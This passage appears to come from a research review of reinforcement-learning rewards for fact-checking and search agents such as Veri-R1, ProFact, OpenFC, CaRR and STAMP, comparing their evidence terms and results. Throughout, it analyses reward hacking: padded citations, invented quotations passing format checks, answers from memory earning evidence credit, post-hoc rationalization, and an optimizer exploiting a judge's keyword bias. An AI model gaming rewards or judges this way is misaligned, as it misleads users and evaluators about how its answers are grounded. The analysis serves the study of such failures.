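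| Test set | Model | Label accuracy | Verification accuracy | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | Qwen | 49.55 → 61.22 | 24.15 → 36.28 | 16.89 → 28.91 |
| FEVEROUS | Llama | 41.38 → 53.17 | 19.27 → 26.30 | 13.27 → 19.27 |
| EX-FEVER | Qwen | 42.71 → 61.09 | 19.90 → 32.45 | 17.62 → 31.69 |
| EX-FEVER | Llama | 37.26 → 59.32 | 20.15 → 30.29 | 17.24 → 28.52 |
| FEVER | Qwen | 62.78 → 69.56 | 47.22 → 55.89 | 19.00 → 49.11 |
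| FEVER | Llama | 53.78 → 68.44 | 37.67 → 53.11 | 13.11 → 40.11 |
| SciFact | Qwen | 54.43 → 63.43 | 37.27 → 43.18 | 22.78 → 38.82 |
| SciFact | Llama | 47.54 → 66.53 | 24.75 → 44.30 | 14.35 → 31.65 |
| HOVER | Qwen | 62.30 → 63.70 | 50.50 → 55.10 | 46.30 → 53.70 |
| HOVER | Llama | 56.00 → 65.40 | 36.30 → 54.90 | 31.70 → 52.60 |

Every figure rose, and other kinds of training produced lower joint accuracy. After the team trained Qwen to imitate reasoning written by GPT-4o, its joint accuracy on FEVER was 19.89%, hardly better than before training. The team also trained a version with the same reward but supplied the evidence in the prompt, so it never practised searching. Its label accuracy of 67.22% was close to that of the policy that searched during training, but its joint accuracy was only 30.11%.

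### Did the policies learn to pad?

Padding decreased for Qwen on FEVER, even though the gate favors padding over leaving out a gold item. The gap between verification and joint accuracy, which measures correct verdicts that cite all the gold evidence plus something extra, shrank from 28.2 points to 6.8.

The gap understates how common padding was at the start, because NEI claims can't contribute to it. If we leave them out, 93% of Qwen's correct answers with complete evidence on FEVER had extra citations before training, and 18% did afterwards. This share fell for both models on all five test sets. The raw gap grew slightly in three of the ten comparisons, but only because more answers had complete evidence.

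This fits the calculation that the formula discourages padding once some rollouts cite exactly, and so does the padding that persisted on refuted FEVEROUS claims. Exact citations were rare on those claims before training, and 63% of the trained Qwen policy's fully evidenced correct answers still had extra citations, compared with 80% for Llama. An untrained GPT-4o also padded heavily on these claims, so the annotators may have recorded less evidence than a careful reader would cite.

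Most of the gain in joint accuracy came from removing extra evidence. Qwen's joint accuracy on FEVER rose by 30.1 points, of which 21.4 came from a smaller gap between verification accuracy and joint accuracy, and 8.7 from higher verification accuracy. GPT-4o had higher label accuracy on FEVER than the trained Qwen policy (74.33% against 69.56%) and higher verification accuracy (60.44% against 55.89%), but lower joint accuracy (41.11% against 49.11%). After training, the small model was better than GPT-4o at selecting exactly the evidence annotators would select, but still worse at finding the evidence and judging the claim. Exact selection gives readers less to read, but it is a narrower skill than the term "joint accuracy" suggests.

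### Correct verdicts without the gold evidence

The gate was meant to discourage correct verdicts reached without enough evidence, yet many remained. On supported and refuted EX-FEVER claims, 79% of Qwen's correct verdicts lacked the complete gold evidence before training, and 74% still did afterwards. The pattern was strongest for refuted claims. The trained policy correctly answered "refuted" on 63.50% of them, but did so with complete gold evidence on only 10.65%. (He and colleagues' appendix prints the label accuracies behind these figures under FEVEROUS, but they average to the reported total only for EX-FEVER.)

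Some of these answers may be guesses or recollections, but others may be good fact-checking. If one part of a three-part claim is false, a single passage can refute the claim, although the annotators may have recorded a passage for every part. Stopping after one part is a mistake when the answer is "supported", but it can be logically sound when the answer is "refuted". The gate applies the same requirement to both, and the scores cannot distinguish a sound early stop from a lucky guess.

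### The results for NEI

He et al. relaxed the evidence requirement for NEI claims in testing as well as in training. In their tables, NEI claims have the same score on all three measures, so "joint accuracy" for these claims is just label accuracy. The same is true of the scores for HOVER's "not supported" claims.

This matters most on SciFact, where the trained Qwen policy's joint accuracy was 90.30% for NEI, 14.77% for refuted claims and 11.39% for supported ones. NEI contributes 30.1 of the 38.8 points in the average of these three figures, and a system that always answered NEI would score 33.3. The improvement in label accuracy also came almost entirely from NEI, which rose from 63.71% to 90.30%, while label accuracy on supported claims fell from 48.52% to 45.57%. The share of supported claims for which the policy both gave the correct label and found complete evidence fell from 26.58%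 before training to 19.41% after.

He and colleagues attribute the NEI gains to more cautious predictions based on evidence. The exemption from the gate could produce the same pattern, since it favors NEI after a failed search, and searches probably fail more often on scientific abstracts than on the Wikipedia text used in training. However, the policies did not default to NEI on every dataset. On FEVER, Qwen's NEI accuracy rose by less than 5 points, while its verification accuracy rose from 48.33% to 58.00% on supported claims and from 43.00% to 54.67% on refuted ones. Llama's NEI accuracy on FEVEROUS fell. The SciFact result therefore looks like poor adaptation to unfamiliar material, to which the reward may have contributed. A version trained without the exemption would help settle this, but He and colleagues did not train one.

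### What happened without the evidence term or the gate

To test the evidence term, He and colleagues trained Qwen without it and tracked the evidence score, the same fraction the evidence term uses. The score rose for about 40 training steps and then declined, whereas with the evidence term it kept improving. The decline shows that learning to give good verdicts does not by itself produce good citations. The policy may have stopped citing gold items or started padding its citations. Padding is plausible if the gate remained in place, because a reward with the gate but no evidence term does not penalize extra citations.

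The second ablation removed the gate but kept the evidence term, and both models had lower verification accuracy throughout training. For Qwen, the share of answers that covered all the gold evidence fell sharply after about 60 steps, then gradually recovered but stayed below the gated version's. He and colleagues conclude that the policy had learned a shortcut and that the gate prevents such reward hacking.

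That interpretation is reasonable, but coverage can also fall because the policy has started citing more selectively, which is less worrying. Without the gate, selective citation earns a higher reward than padding, and a selective policy will leave out some gold items. Counting the citations in each answer would distinguish the two explanations, because a selective policy would still cite something.

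For both ablations, He and colleagues report only training curves and no test results, so it is unknown how much of the rise in joint accuracy or label accuracy would have happened with a reward for verdicts alone. ProFact's ablation measures this, but for a different kind of evidence term.

### ProFact's reward for wording at each stage

ProFact works on AVeriTeC's real-world claims in three stages. The policy first writes up to five questions whose answers would help to check the claim. It then takes the questions one at a time, searching a fixed store of web documents and writing an answer to each. Finally, it gives one of the four AVeriTeC verdicts. The reward has a part for each stage:

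$$R=\operatorname{Match}(Q,Q^*)+\operatorname{Match}(H,H^*)+c$$

$Q$ is the set of questions the policy wrote, and $H$ is its set of question-and-answer pairs. $Q^*$ and $H^*$ are the annotators' versions. $\operatorname{Match}$ is the METEOR word-overlap score under the best one-to-one pairing, as in the original AVeriTeC score, and $c$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. A correct verdict earns its full point however poor the questions and answers are, because there is no evidence gate.

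Yang and colleagues added the two text scores because a verdict reward comes only at the end and doesn't show which earlier decision helped. *GRACE* (2026), which rewards evidence in question answering with a similar overlap measure, also argues for graded scores because exact matches are hard to achieve, and an all-or-nothing reward would give a model no feedback on a partly correct extraction.

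The ablation removes both text scores and keeps the verdict reward. Yang and colleagues ran it on four models and tested them on AVeriTeC's 500 development claims. Each table cell gives the result with the verdict-only reward first, then with the stage rewards.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | AVeriTeC score (%) | Question match (×100) | Question-and-answer match (×100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.60 → 68.80 | 34.40 → 47.80 | 38.98 → 46.01 | 27.20 → 31.14 |
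| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.80 → 70.20 | 31.00 → 48.00 | 33.79 → 45.26 | 25.67 → 30.36 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.00 → 69.60 | 39.00 → 46.20 | 39.23 → 46.08 | 27.88 → 30.11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.20 → 70.28 | 35.40 → 46.40 | 40.29 → 46.05 | 27.26 → 30.02 |

The AVeriTeC score changed the most, rising by 17 points for Qwen2.5-7B. Much of this gain comes from the evidence cutoff of 0.25. The model's average match was 0.257 with the verdict-only reward, so many claims were presumably near the cutoff, and a modest improvement in wording could move many of them above it. With the verdict-only reward, 49% of the model's correct verdicts passed the evidence test, compared with 68% with stage rewards. If that share had stayed at 49%, the gain in accuracy would have raised the AVeriTeC score by less than 4 points.

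The accuracy gains are smaller, but they are better evidence that the stage rewards improved fact-checking, because accuracy doesn't depend on METEOR. All four models improved, by 3.6 to 7.4 points, or about 18 to 37 claims out of 500. The verdict-only models were also weak in absolute terms. According to Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 61.0% of the development claims have the gold label "refuted", so a system that always gave that verdict would score only 1.8 points below the verdict-only Qwen2.5-7B. A policy that learned mainly to answer "refuted" would have a similar accuracy, but Yang and colleagues do not break their results down by verdict.

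### What the wording scores can miss

ProFact's text scores reward an answer written from memory as much as the same answer found in a document. In one AVeriTeC example, about whether the United States had reduced its greenhouse gas emissions, a gold answer gives total US emissions in 2007 as 7,371 million metric tons. A model that wrote this sentence from memory with the wrong number would lose credit for only one word. ProFact's procedure also accepts an answer before the policy has searched at all. Yang and colleagues report the time and tokens used per claim but not the number of searches, so the results do not show how often the policy answered before searching.

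Better-worded questions raise both text scores, even if the answers are no better, because the second score compares each question and answer joined together. For Qwen2.5-7B, the question match rose by 11.5 points and the combined match by 4.7, so some of the apparent improvement in evidence may be an improvement in questions. Better questions can still be valuable because they lead to better searches, but they don't ensure that the answers are reliable.

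Schlichtkrull and colleagues adopted METEOR for AVeriTeC in 2023, citing findings that it agrees well with human judgments of similarity, though they recommended human evaluation as more reliable. After METEOR agreed poorly with human ratings in the 2024 competition, Akhtar and colleagues dropped it for 2025. ProFact, published in 2026, still used METEOR both as a reward and as a test.

Yang and colleagues argue that ProFact learned to do more than overlap with the gold text. They compare it with HerO, an earlier system that finds evidence with separate components. With Qwen2.5-7B, HerO had a slightly higher question-and-answer match than ProFact (30.54 against 30.36) but a lower AVeriTeC score (42.8 against 48.0). This is weaker support than it appears, because the AVeriTeC score depends on how many claims pass the cutoff, and that number can differ between two systems with the same average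 match. ProFact's accuracy was 2.4 points higher, a real but small advantage on 500 claims.

### OpenFC: training without an evidence term

*OpenFC* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B to check claims on the open web. The model can search or open a page up to 30 times in total, then gives a verdict and a short rationale. A correct verdict earns 1 point and correct formatting earns 0.05. Rollouts can earn up to 0.15 more for making few tool calls, but only if they make more than three, so the model cannot earn the bonus by stopping immediately. The size of the bonus depends on how many calls a rollout makes compared with the shortest correct rollout in its group that made more than three. If that rollout used five calls, rollouts with five or six calls get the full bonus, those with seven or eight get half, and those with nine or ten get a quarter. The reward does not compare the rationale with gold evidence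 or with the pages the model read.

Instead, the designers tried to control how the model gathers evidence. Before reinforcement learning, they trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 4,361 attempts by a larger search agent. GPT-5.1 had reviewed each step after the first, without seeing the gold label, and corrected unsupported reasoning, invented observations and premature verdicts. The designers kept only attempts that ended in the gold label and used more than three tool calls. The search environment also removes pages that are undated or published after the claim, and blocks fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact.

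The block prevents a policy from copying a published verdict. This is a real risk, since Schlichtkrull and colleagues discovered during the 2024 competition that their document store contained fact-checkers' articles about some of the test claims. But the filters apply only to what the policy retrieves, so they can't remove what Qwen3-8B may have learned from the same articles in its original training. GPT-5.1's supervision was also limited, because it ended before reinforcement learning began.

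Reinforcement learning raised average verdict accuracy over six datasets from 57.73% to 70.39%. On two of the three datasets that supplied training claims, accuracy rose by 20.7 points (SciFact) and 22.4 points (QuanTemp++, a set of claims about numbers and dates). On the three datasets not used in training, it rose by 16.9 points for a set of health claims but only 3 to 4 points for the other two.

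The ablations start from the same model but change the reinforcement learning. "Plain GRPO" omits the tool bonus. It also omits the label weights, which enlarge updates on claims whose gold label is "not enough information" (NEI) or conflicting evidence. ClaimPlus contains recent claims that the policy never saw in training. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each verdict, so rare verdicts count as much as common ones.

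| Training | AVeriTeC accuracy (%) | AVeriTeC macro-F1 (%) | ClaimPlus accuracy (%) | Searches per claim | Pages opened per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 66.20 | 46.49 | 62.50 | 7.20 | 2.72 |
| Plain GRPO | 71.60 | 37.80 | 52.50 | 5.99 | 2.02 |
| With label weights | 74.00 | 41.37 | 58.75 | 4.33 | 2.11 |
| With tool bonus | 70.60 | 40.68 | 60.00 | 7.61 | 0.59 |
| With both | 75.40 | 52.20 | 65.63 | 6.72 | 2.35 |

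Plain GRPO raised accuracy on AVeriTeC but lowered macro-F1 by almost 9 points, so it got better at common verdicts and worse at rare ones. It also lost 10 points on ClaimPlus. Verdict rewards can therefore teach a policy which answers are common in its training data, and rising accuracy can hide this.

With the tool bonus alone, the policy made about as many calls in total as under plain GRPO, but it opened only 0.59 pages per claim instead of 2.02. This may be because a single search call can run three queries, while opening a page takes a whole call. The policy must have relied mostly on the short extracts in search results or on knowledge already in the model, yet its accuracy on QuanTemp++ was 85.73%, compared with 73.61% for plain GRPO. Accuracy alone would therefore not reveal the drop in page visits. Adding the label weights restored the page visits. Each variant had only one training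 run, so chance may explain part of these differences.

In *OpenFC*, some aspects of searching improved without an evidence term. On QuanTemp++, the share of exactly repeated queries and page visits fell from 8.27% to 0.19% during reinforcement learning, and the retrieved text became slightly more varied. The paper does not report whether the rationales matched gold evidence or whether the pages supported them.

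OpenFC and ProFact were both tested on the 500 AVeriTeC development claims, so their results are roughly comparable. With Qwen3-8B, OpenFC reached 75.40% verdict accuracy without an evidence term in its reward, and ProFact reached 70.28% with one. High verdict accuracy is therefore possible without rewarding citations, but the gap doesn't show that evidence terms are harmful, because OpenFC also had the live web and was first trained on supervised examples. *Coordinating Search-Informed Reasoning and Reasoning-Guided Search in Claim Verification* (2026) also does without a citation reward. It describes a reasoning agent and a search agent that learn from outcome-based rewards, and reports strong results on EX-FEVER and HOVER.

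### Why higher evidence scores do not establish faithfulness

Veri-R1 and ProFact improved most on measures close to the ones they trained on. Veri-R1's evidence score is also the evidence term in its reward, and its joint accuracy relies on the same kind of annotation. ProFact's question-and-answer match is part of its reward and also determines which verdicts count towards its AVeriTeC score. He and colleagues tested on new datasets, which shows that a skill carries over to new claims but not that a different measure of evidence quality would also have improved. Yang and colleagues could have obtained a partly independent check by rescoring ProFact's answers with the model judge that the AVeriTeC organisers adopted in 2025.

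Even a perfect measure of evidence overlap would not show whether the verdict depended on the evidence. *From Noisy Retrieval to Decision Evidence* (2026) measures both verdicts and evidence overlap, but explicitly does not treat higher overlap as proof that an explanation caused a decision. The improvement in verdicts under ProFact's stage rewards may be a sign that verdicts depend on the evidence, because useful evidence should help. But the text scores also give the policy more frequent feedback and train it to ask the questions a fact-checker would ask. Either effect could improve verdicts without making each one depend on the answers meant to support it.

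Yang and colleagues found that their larger models were not consistently more accurate than the smaller ones. They suggest that larger models may depend more on knowledge from their original training, which can draw them away from the retrieved evidence. They did not test this explanation. A test would require changing or withholding the evidence to see whether the verdict changed, and none of the training experiments with Veri-R1, ProFact or OpenFC included one for the trained policy.

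*OpenFC* compares untrained systems with and without web search. On AVeriTeC, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right on 53.40% of claims without any tools and on 77.00% with web search. On SciFact, its accuracy was 79.26% in both conditions. Search may have corrected some SciFact verdicts and made others wrong, but it did not improve overall accuracy, so a policy with similar knowledge could answer most of those claims correctly without searching and add suitable citations afterwards.

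## Training experiments in which a model judges the evidence

Annotators have rarely recorded gold evidence for claims and questions on the open web. A model judge helps because it can read any page the policy cites and decide whether the page supports a statement. But the judge still needs something definite to check against. *STAMP* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that judging each step of an open-web search is difficult because there is often no reference for what evidence the step should have found. Designers have therefore given judges a source document, a list of facts implied by the question, or gold facts that the cited text may express in any wording.

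### SEVA: rewarding the form of an explanation

Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *SEVA*, scored explanations with neither gold evidence nor a judge. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to check a claim against a document supplied with it, so the model does not search. One claim says that 60% of participants "significantly improved", while the source says only that 60% of subjects showed improvement. The trained model matches the percentages, marks "significantly improved" as not found, and answers "not attributable" with a confidence of 0.85. It also names the type of error and suggests deleting "significantly". The reward has a term for each part of this output:

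$$R=0.10\,F+0.30\,A+0.30\,C+0.15\,L+0.15\,D+K$$

$F$ scores the format, $A$ the passages matched between claim and source, and $C$ the reasoning steps. These process terms make up 70% of the weight, and the outcome terms make up the other 30%. Of the outcome terms, $L$ is 1 for a correct label, and $D$ scores the diagnosis of the error. $K$ adds at most 0.15 for a confident correct label and subtracts at most 0.10 for a confident wrong one. Yuan and colleagues estimate that good reasoning with a wrong label receives about 0.63, and a correct label with poor reasoning about 0.28.

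However, the program that computes $A$ and $C$ checks only form. A matched passage gets full marks if its fields contain text of a reasonable length and a valid status. A reasoning step needs a valid judgment, an explanation of at least ten characters and at least five characters of source evidence. The program does not check whether the quoted words appear in the document, so an invented quotation scores as high as a real one. The score for $A$ rose from 0.917 to 0.997 in training, which shows that the model learned to produce the required format. The macro-F1 of its labels on 1,590 test claims rose from 64.9 to 69.0, which is better evidence that its checking improved.

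The diagnosis term has a similar weakness. On an unsupported claim, the model gets full marks for naming any of six error types and writing a short fix, even if the error type is wrong, and gets nothing if it names no error. On a supported claim, naming an error still earns 0.3, so naming one is the safer choice when the model is uncertain. Yuan and colleagues blame this term for the trained model's bias towards "not attributable". After reinforcement learning, the model wrongly rejected 35.9% of supported claims, up from 31.8%, although it also accepted fewer unsupported ones.

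### Whether a binary reward leaves nothing to learn from

Yuan and colleagues adopted the process terms because a binary reward, which gave 1 for a correct label in a readable output and 0 otherwise, had failed. After 350 training steps, macro-F1 was still below 65 and 28% of outputs were unreadable, the same as at the start. They attribute this to "advantage collapse", in which the rewards within a group differ too little for GRPO to learn from them. Only about 37% of rollouts succeeded initially, so most of the eight rollouts in a group received 0. They prove that the spread of binary rewards shrinks to zero as the success rate approaches 0 or 1.

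The proof does not explain a failure at a 37% success rate. If rollouts succeed independently at that rate, 97% of groups of eight contain both successes and failures. A small spread in rewards doesn't make the advantages small, since a single success among eight gets +2.65. The reported advantages under the binary reward lay between −0.15 and +0.12, yet the largest advantage in any mixed group of eight is at least 0.35. Perhaps each claim was consistently easy or hard for the model, so most groups were unanimous and gave no signal, or perhaps something else in the setup weakened the signal.

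The result is still a useful warning about outputs with many parts, where one formatting mistake hides everything the model did well. But it does not hold for all verdict rewards, since OpenFC's accuracy on AVeriTeC rose with a reward for little more than the verdict. The exact weight on process does not seem critical either. Macro-F1 was 67.2 with 90% of the weight on process, 69.0 with 70%, 68.1 with 50% and 66.8 with 30%. The two best results differ by about 14 claims.

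### DecomposeRL: judging questions and answers

Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026), in *DECOMPOSERL*, used a judge to check what the explanation says. Their policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, also receives the document. It splits the claim into questions, answers each one from the document, and then answers "supported" or "refuted". The judge is the larger Qwen3-32B. They trained with GRPO on 5,464 claims, and the reward is the plain sum of seven terms:

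$$R=R_{\text{format}}+R_{\text{verdict}}+R_{\text{count}}+R_{\text{diversity}}+R_{\text{coverage}}+R_{\text{necessity}}+R_{\text{joint}}$$

The table shows what each term depends on and how accuracy changed when the team removed it. Accuracy is balanced, so each type of verdict counts equally. The last two columns give average accuracy, in per cent, over nine benchmarks related to the training data and over two others.

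| Term | What earns the reward | Scored against the document? | Nine related benchmarks, without the term | Two others, without the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Well-formed questions, answers and verdict | No | Training collapsed | Training collapsed |
| Verdict | Matching the gold label | No | Training collapsed | Training collapsed |
| Count | About as many questions as a reference list | No | 86.2 | 68.1 |
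| Diversity | Questions that differ from each other | No | 85.7 | 66.6 |
| Coverage | Answers from which the judge reaches the gold label | No | 86.2 | 65.9 |
| Necessity | Answers without which the judge no longer reaches it | No | 86.2 | 65.0 |
| Joint | Answerable, single-point questions with faithful answers | Yes | 85.6 | 67.8 |
| *All seven terms kept* | | | 86.3 | 69.8 |

Only the joint term checks evidence. For each question, the judge decides whether the document can answer it, whether the question concerns a single point, and whether the answer contradicts or goes beyond the document. The term multiplies these three scores and averages the products over the questions, so the other scores cannot offset a failure on one. If the policy answers "I don't know", the term leaves out the score for the answer.

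Inventing an answer can still increase the policy's reward. If the document does not answer a question, the product in the joint term is zero whether the policy invents an answer or responds that it doesn't know. For coverage, the judge is given only the claim and the answers, so an invented answer that leads it to the gold label adds a point for coverage without reducing the joint term.

The team first asked the judge to rate how relevant each question was, but it rated almost every question at about 0.9, including tangential ones. They replaced this rating with the necessity term, which they computed by removing one answer at a time and having the judge give a verdict from the rest. An answer scores 1 if the judge needs it to reach the gold label, 0.5 if it is redundant, and −1 if removing it turns a wrong verdict into a right one. The rollout receives the lowest score among its answers.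 Because the removal changes only the judge's input, the term shows which answers the judge needed. It does not establish that the evidence is faithful, since the policy may have reached its verdict without any of those answers.

The ablation measures only verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the joint term made answers more faithful to the document. Its strongest result, on the two other benchmarks, is also less secure than it appears. Every version with a term removed scored below the untrained model prompted to reason step by step (68.5%), and the full version scored only 1.3 points above it. Roy Dipta and colleagues state that neither benchmark contributed to training, but their table of sources lists 1,069 training claims from one of them, LLM-AggreFact.

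### CaRR: cited facts must connect to the answer

Search agents that answer questions face the same problem as claim verifiers, often over dozens of searches. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) examined agents rewarded only for a correct final answer. One question asked who took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. Its clues led from a charity for three health organizations, through a city of stone buildings that was once a capital, to the road. The agent found the road and correctly answered the St. Lawrence Parks Commission. Along the way, it considered whether the city was Ottawa (it was Kingston, Ontario), then left the city out of its explanation. It received the same outcome reward as if it had checked every clue.

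The agent had taken a shortcut, which can fail on harder questions. When the same agent was asked for the nationality of a journalist whom a spy had helped with a novel, it couldn't identify the spy. It guessed that the journalist was a certain American columnist and cited the columnist's Wikipedia page. The journalist was Australian, but if he had been American, the answer would have earned the full reward despite resting on the wrong person.

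Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR) score how much of the question an answer has documented. Before training, a language model splits each question into single facts, called rubrics, with placeholders for the people, places and things the agent has to find. The score then takes three steps:

1. The judge, DeepSeek-v3.2, looks for the name of each hidden entity in the final answer. A rubric goes forward only if the answer names all its entities.
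2. The judge decides whether the cited pages fully support the completed rubric. It sees only content that the agent retrieved, from at most 20 cited addresses, a limit meant to prevent mass citation.
3. A program links rubrics that share an entity and keeps those with a path to the final answer.

The score $r$ is the share of all rubrics that pass. The connection requirement stops an agent from collecting true but useless facts, such as a well-documented charity in the wrong city. The method needs no recorded gold passages, and the names need not match a reference list. But it relies on artificial questions built from chains of facts, and Zhang, Lv and colleagues acknowledge that it may not transfer directly to questions with unstated requirements.

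Their training method, C-GRPO, combines $r$ with the outcome $o$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise:

$$R_i=0.7\,o_i+0.3\,o_i\,\frac{r_i}{\max_j r_j}$$

Only correct answers earn evidence points. Suppose the best rollout in a group satisfies 90% of the rubrics and a shortcut satisfies 30%. If both answers are correct, they earn 1.0 and 0.8. In a group of six thorough rollouts and two shortcuts, the mean reward is 0.95, so the shortcuts fall below it and training discourages them. In a group of two thorough rollouts, two shortcuts and four wrong answers, the mean is 0.45, so training reinforces the shortcuts. The penalty therefore works mainly on questions the policy can already answer. Because scores are divided by the group's best, a correct answer that satisfies only one rubric in ten earns full marks if no other rollout satisfies more.

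The team trained models of 4 and 30 billion parameters on 2,234 questions. They then compared the 30-billion-parameter agents on questions that all of them had solved from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. Each question had 10.1 rubrics on average, of which 4.5 passed all three steps before reinforcement learning. Training on outcomes alone lowered this to 4.0, so correct answers became less well documented. C-GRPO raised it to 5.2, but about half the rubrics were still unsatisfied.

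In the ablations, which used the smaller model, accuracy on BrowseComp was 17.5% with the full method, 16.5% without the naming step and 15.1% without the connection requirement. It fell to 13.3% when wrong answers could also earn rubric points, below the 14.7% from outcome reward alone. Zhang, Lv and colleagues explain that in groups with few correct answers, well-documented wrong ones then received positive advantages. Veri-R1 also gives evidence points to wrong verdicts, yet its accuracy rose, so the risk probably depends on how often a policy fails and how heavily evidence is weighted in its reward.

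The C-GRPO experiments do not show that answers depended on the citations. During training, the agents made more and more tool calls, which the team interprets as gathering evidence "to support and verify their predicted answer". The extra calls are useful checking if they could still change the answer, but if the agent has already settled on it, they are post-rationalization, even if the answer ends up better documented.

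### Coverage and redundancy

Scores that reward finding all the evidence invite padding. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, address this with separate scores for coverage and redundancy. Their judge, GPT-oss-120b, receives a list of gold facts and counts how many the cited passages contain. It also rates how many citations are irrelevant or repetitive, on a scale that the reward converts to 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1, with 1 for more than half. The method standardizes each score within the group, as GRPO does with a total reward, and then adds them:

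$$A_i=2\,z(\text{outcome}_i)+3\,z(\text{coverage}_i)-z(\text{redundancy}_i)$$

Suppose a question has four gold facts, and four rollouts all answer it correctly, so the outcome term is zero. One cites all 15 passages it retrieved and covers all four facts. Another cites three relevant passages and covers three facts. The other two cite nothing.

| Rollout | Coverage | Redundancy | Advantage from coverage alone | Advantage with the penalty |
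|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites all 15 passages | 1.00 | 1 | +3.78 | +2.05 |
| Cites three relevant passages | 0.75 | 0 | +2.10 | +2.68 |
| Cites nothing (two rollouts) | 0.00 | 0 | −2.94 | −2.36 |

With coverage alone, the padded rollout has the highest advantage because it includes the fourth fact. The redundancy penalty removes that gain, so the selective rollout ranks first.

The penalty doesn't always prevent padding. If two rollouts pad and two select, standardizing again turns the differences in coverage and redundancy into +1 and −1. The padded rollouts then get 3 − 1 = +2 and the selective ones −2. In such a group, any extra coverage outweighs any amount of redundancy. The weights can also give a wrong answer with full coverage a higher reward than a correct answer with none, the kind of incentive that harmed C-GRPO's smaller model. Zhang, Fan and colleagues' experiments vary the reward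 for abstaining but not the citation terms, so they don't show how much padding the penalty prevented.

Their results on abstaining are more informative and bear on the NEI exemption in Veri-R1. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions from Wikipedia or reply "not enough information". When they gave a fixed reward of just 0.05 for abstaining, the model abstained on 99.9% of test questions, unless it had first learned to search by imitation. To prevent this, they gave a larger reward for abstaining on questions that an earlier version of the model usually failed, and lowered the reward if the current model abstained too often. After imitation training, and with their best setting, the model abstained on 19.2% of questions. The share of its attempted answers that were correct rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, but the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 55.2% to 52.9%.

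### STAMP: crediting the search that found a document

All these rewards are computed over a whole rollout, and GRPO applies the result equally to its useful and useless searches. Xu and colleagues found that 83.5% of steps in correct rollouts produced none of the evidence the question called for, while 7.0% of steps in incorrect rollouts produced some. Rollouts with no such evidence were still correct 18.0% of the time, compared with 69.1% for those that had verified a required relation. Some of the correct rollouts without this evidence may have found another valid route, but others were presumably guesses or answers from memory.

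STAMP leaves the reward unchanged and adjusts the advantage of individual steps. Each training question comes with a graph of the entities to find and the relations between them. The judge, GPT-5.1, decides which cited documents support each one. Every supported entity or relation is worth 0.03, shared equally among its supporting documents. The credit goes to the step at which a document's address first appeared, up to 0.10 per step. If $c_t$ is the credit of step $t$, its advantage becomes

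$$A_t=A\,\big(1+\operatorname{sign}(A)\,c_t\big)$$

For example, an agent might have to name the English actor married to Claire Danes, and find her page with one search and Hugh Dancy's with another. Both pages identify Dancy, so each earns half of the 0.03 for the entity. Each also earns 0.03 for the relation it supports (the marriage or the nationality), for a total of 0.045. In a rollout with an advantage of +0.58, the two searches get +0.61 and all other steps stay at +0.58. In a failed rollout with an advantage of −1.73, the same searches get −1.65, so training penalizes them slightly less than the other steps. Addresses that never appeared in the rollout earn nothing.

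The table compares accuracy on BrowseComp, in per cent, in the CaRR and STAMP experiments. "Outcome reward" means GRPO with a reward for the final answer only.

| Training | CaRR experiments, 4B model | CaRR experiments, 30B model | STAMP experiments, 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 14.1 | 20.5 | 11.1 |
| Outcome reward | 14.7 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| C-GRPO | 17.5 | 24.8 | 18.3 |
| Outcome reward with STAMP | – | – | 20.9 |
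| C-GRPO with STAMP | – | – | 20.5 |

STAMP improved results with both rewards, but Xu and colleagues did not reproduce C-GRPO's advantage over outcome reward. Averaged over all questions in their three benchmarks, C-GRPO scored 23.6% and outcome reward 24.1%. The two studies used different training questions, search tools and judges, so their results don't directly conflict. Whether citation rubrics improve answers seems to depend on the setup.

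STAMP's gains are sensitive to small changes. Raising the limit per step from 0.10 to 0.15 lowered BrowseComp accuracy from 20.9% to 16.3%, which is below the accuracy with outcome reward alone. A change this small should not have such a large effect, which suggests that chance differences between training runs explain part of the results.

The method also gives credit for finding a document rather than using it, so post-rationalization can earn credit too. Xu and colleagues deliberately credited the step that first exposed a document rather than the step that read it, because many searches find nothing useful.

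### When the judge is wrong

Two of the teams checked their judges' decisions against human judgments. Zhang, Lv and colleagues reviewed 10 rollouts and found that the judge was right about 97.7% of 128 entities and 95.1% of 164 rubrics. Xu and colleagues reviewed 200 and found that the judge was right about 96.04% of entities and 97.31% of relations, and that most disagreements involved evidence that was only implicit.

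Despite these figures, the judge may have accepted a substantial share of the unsupported rubrics. An accuracy of 95.1% on 164 rubrics means eight errors. In the BrowseComp comparison, cited pages supported about 78% of the rubrics for which the same model had named every entity. If that share applied here, about 37 rubrics were unsupported, and the judge passed anywhere from none to more than a fifth of them, depending on how many of the eight errors were wrong acceptances. Wrong acceptances matter more than wrong rejections in a reward, because a policy can learn to produce outputs that the judge wrongly accepts.

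Both teams also checked rollouts from before reinforcement learning, when the policy could not yet have learned what the judge would accept. Random errors mostly add noise to training, but a policy can exploit a consistent error. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes this kind of exploitation in a program that optimized an agent's prompt against a judge. The judge favored certain keywords, so the optimizer made the agent begin every explanation with them. The score rose, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change. Tuning the judge on a small set of examples also made it look more accurate than it was in general. The experiment involved no reinforcement learning, but the pressure on the judge is similar. A convincing check would repeat the human review on rollouts from the end of training, or use a task where researchers can calculate the correct judgment exactly.

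An inaccurate evidence check can be worse than none. When Xu and colleagues replaced STAMP's judge with a search for matching names and keywords, accuracy on BrowseComp fell to 15.6%, below the 18.9% reached with outcome reward alone. Judges that grade individual reasoning steps carry the same risk.

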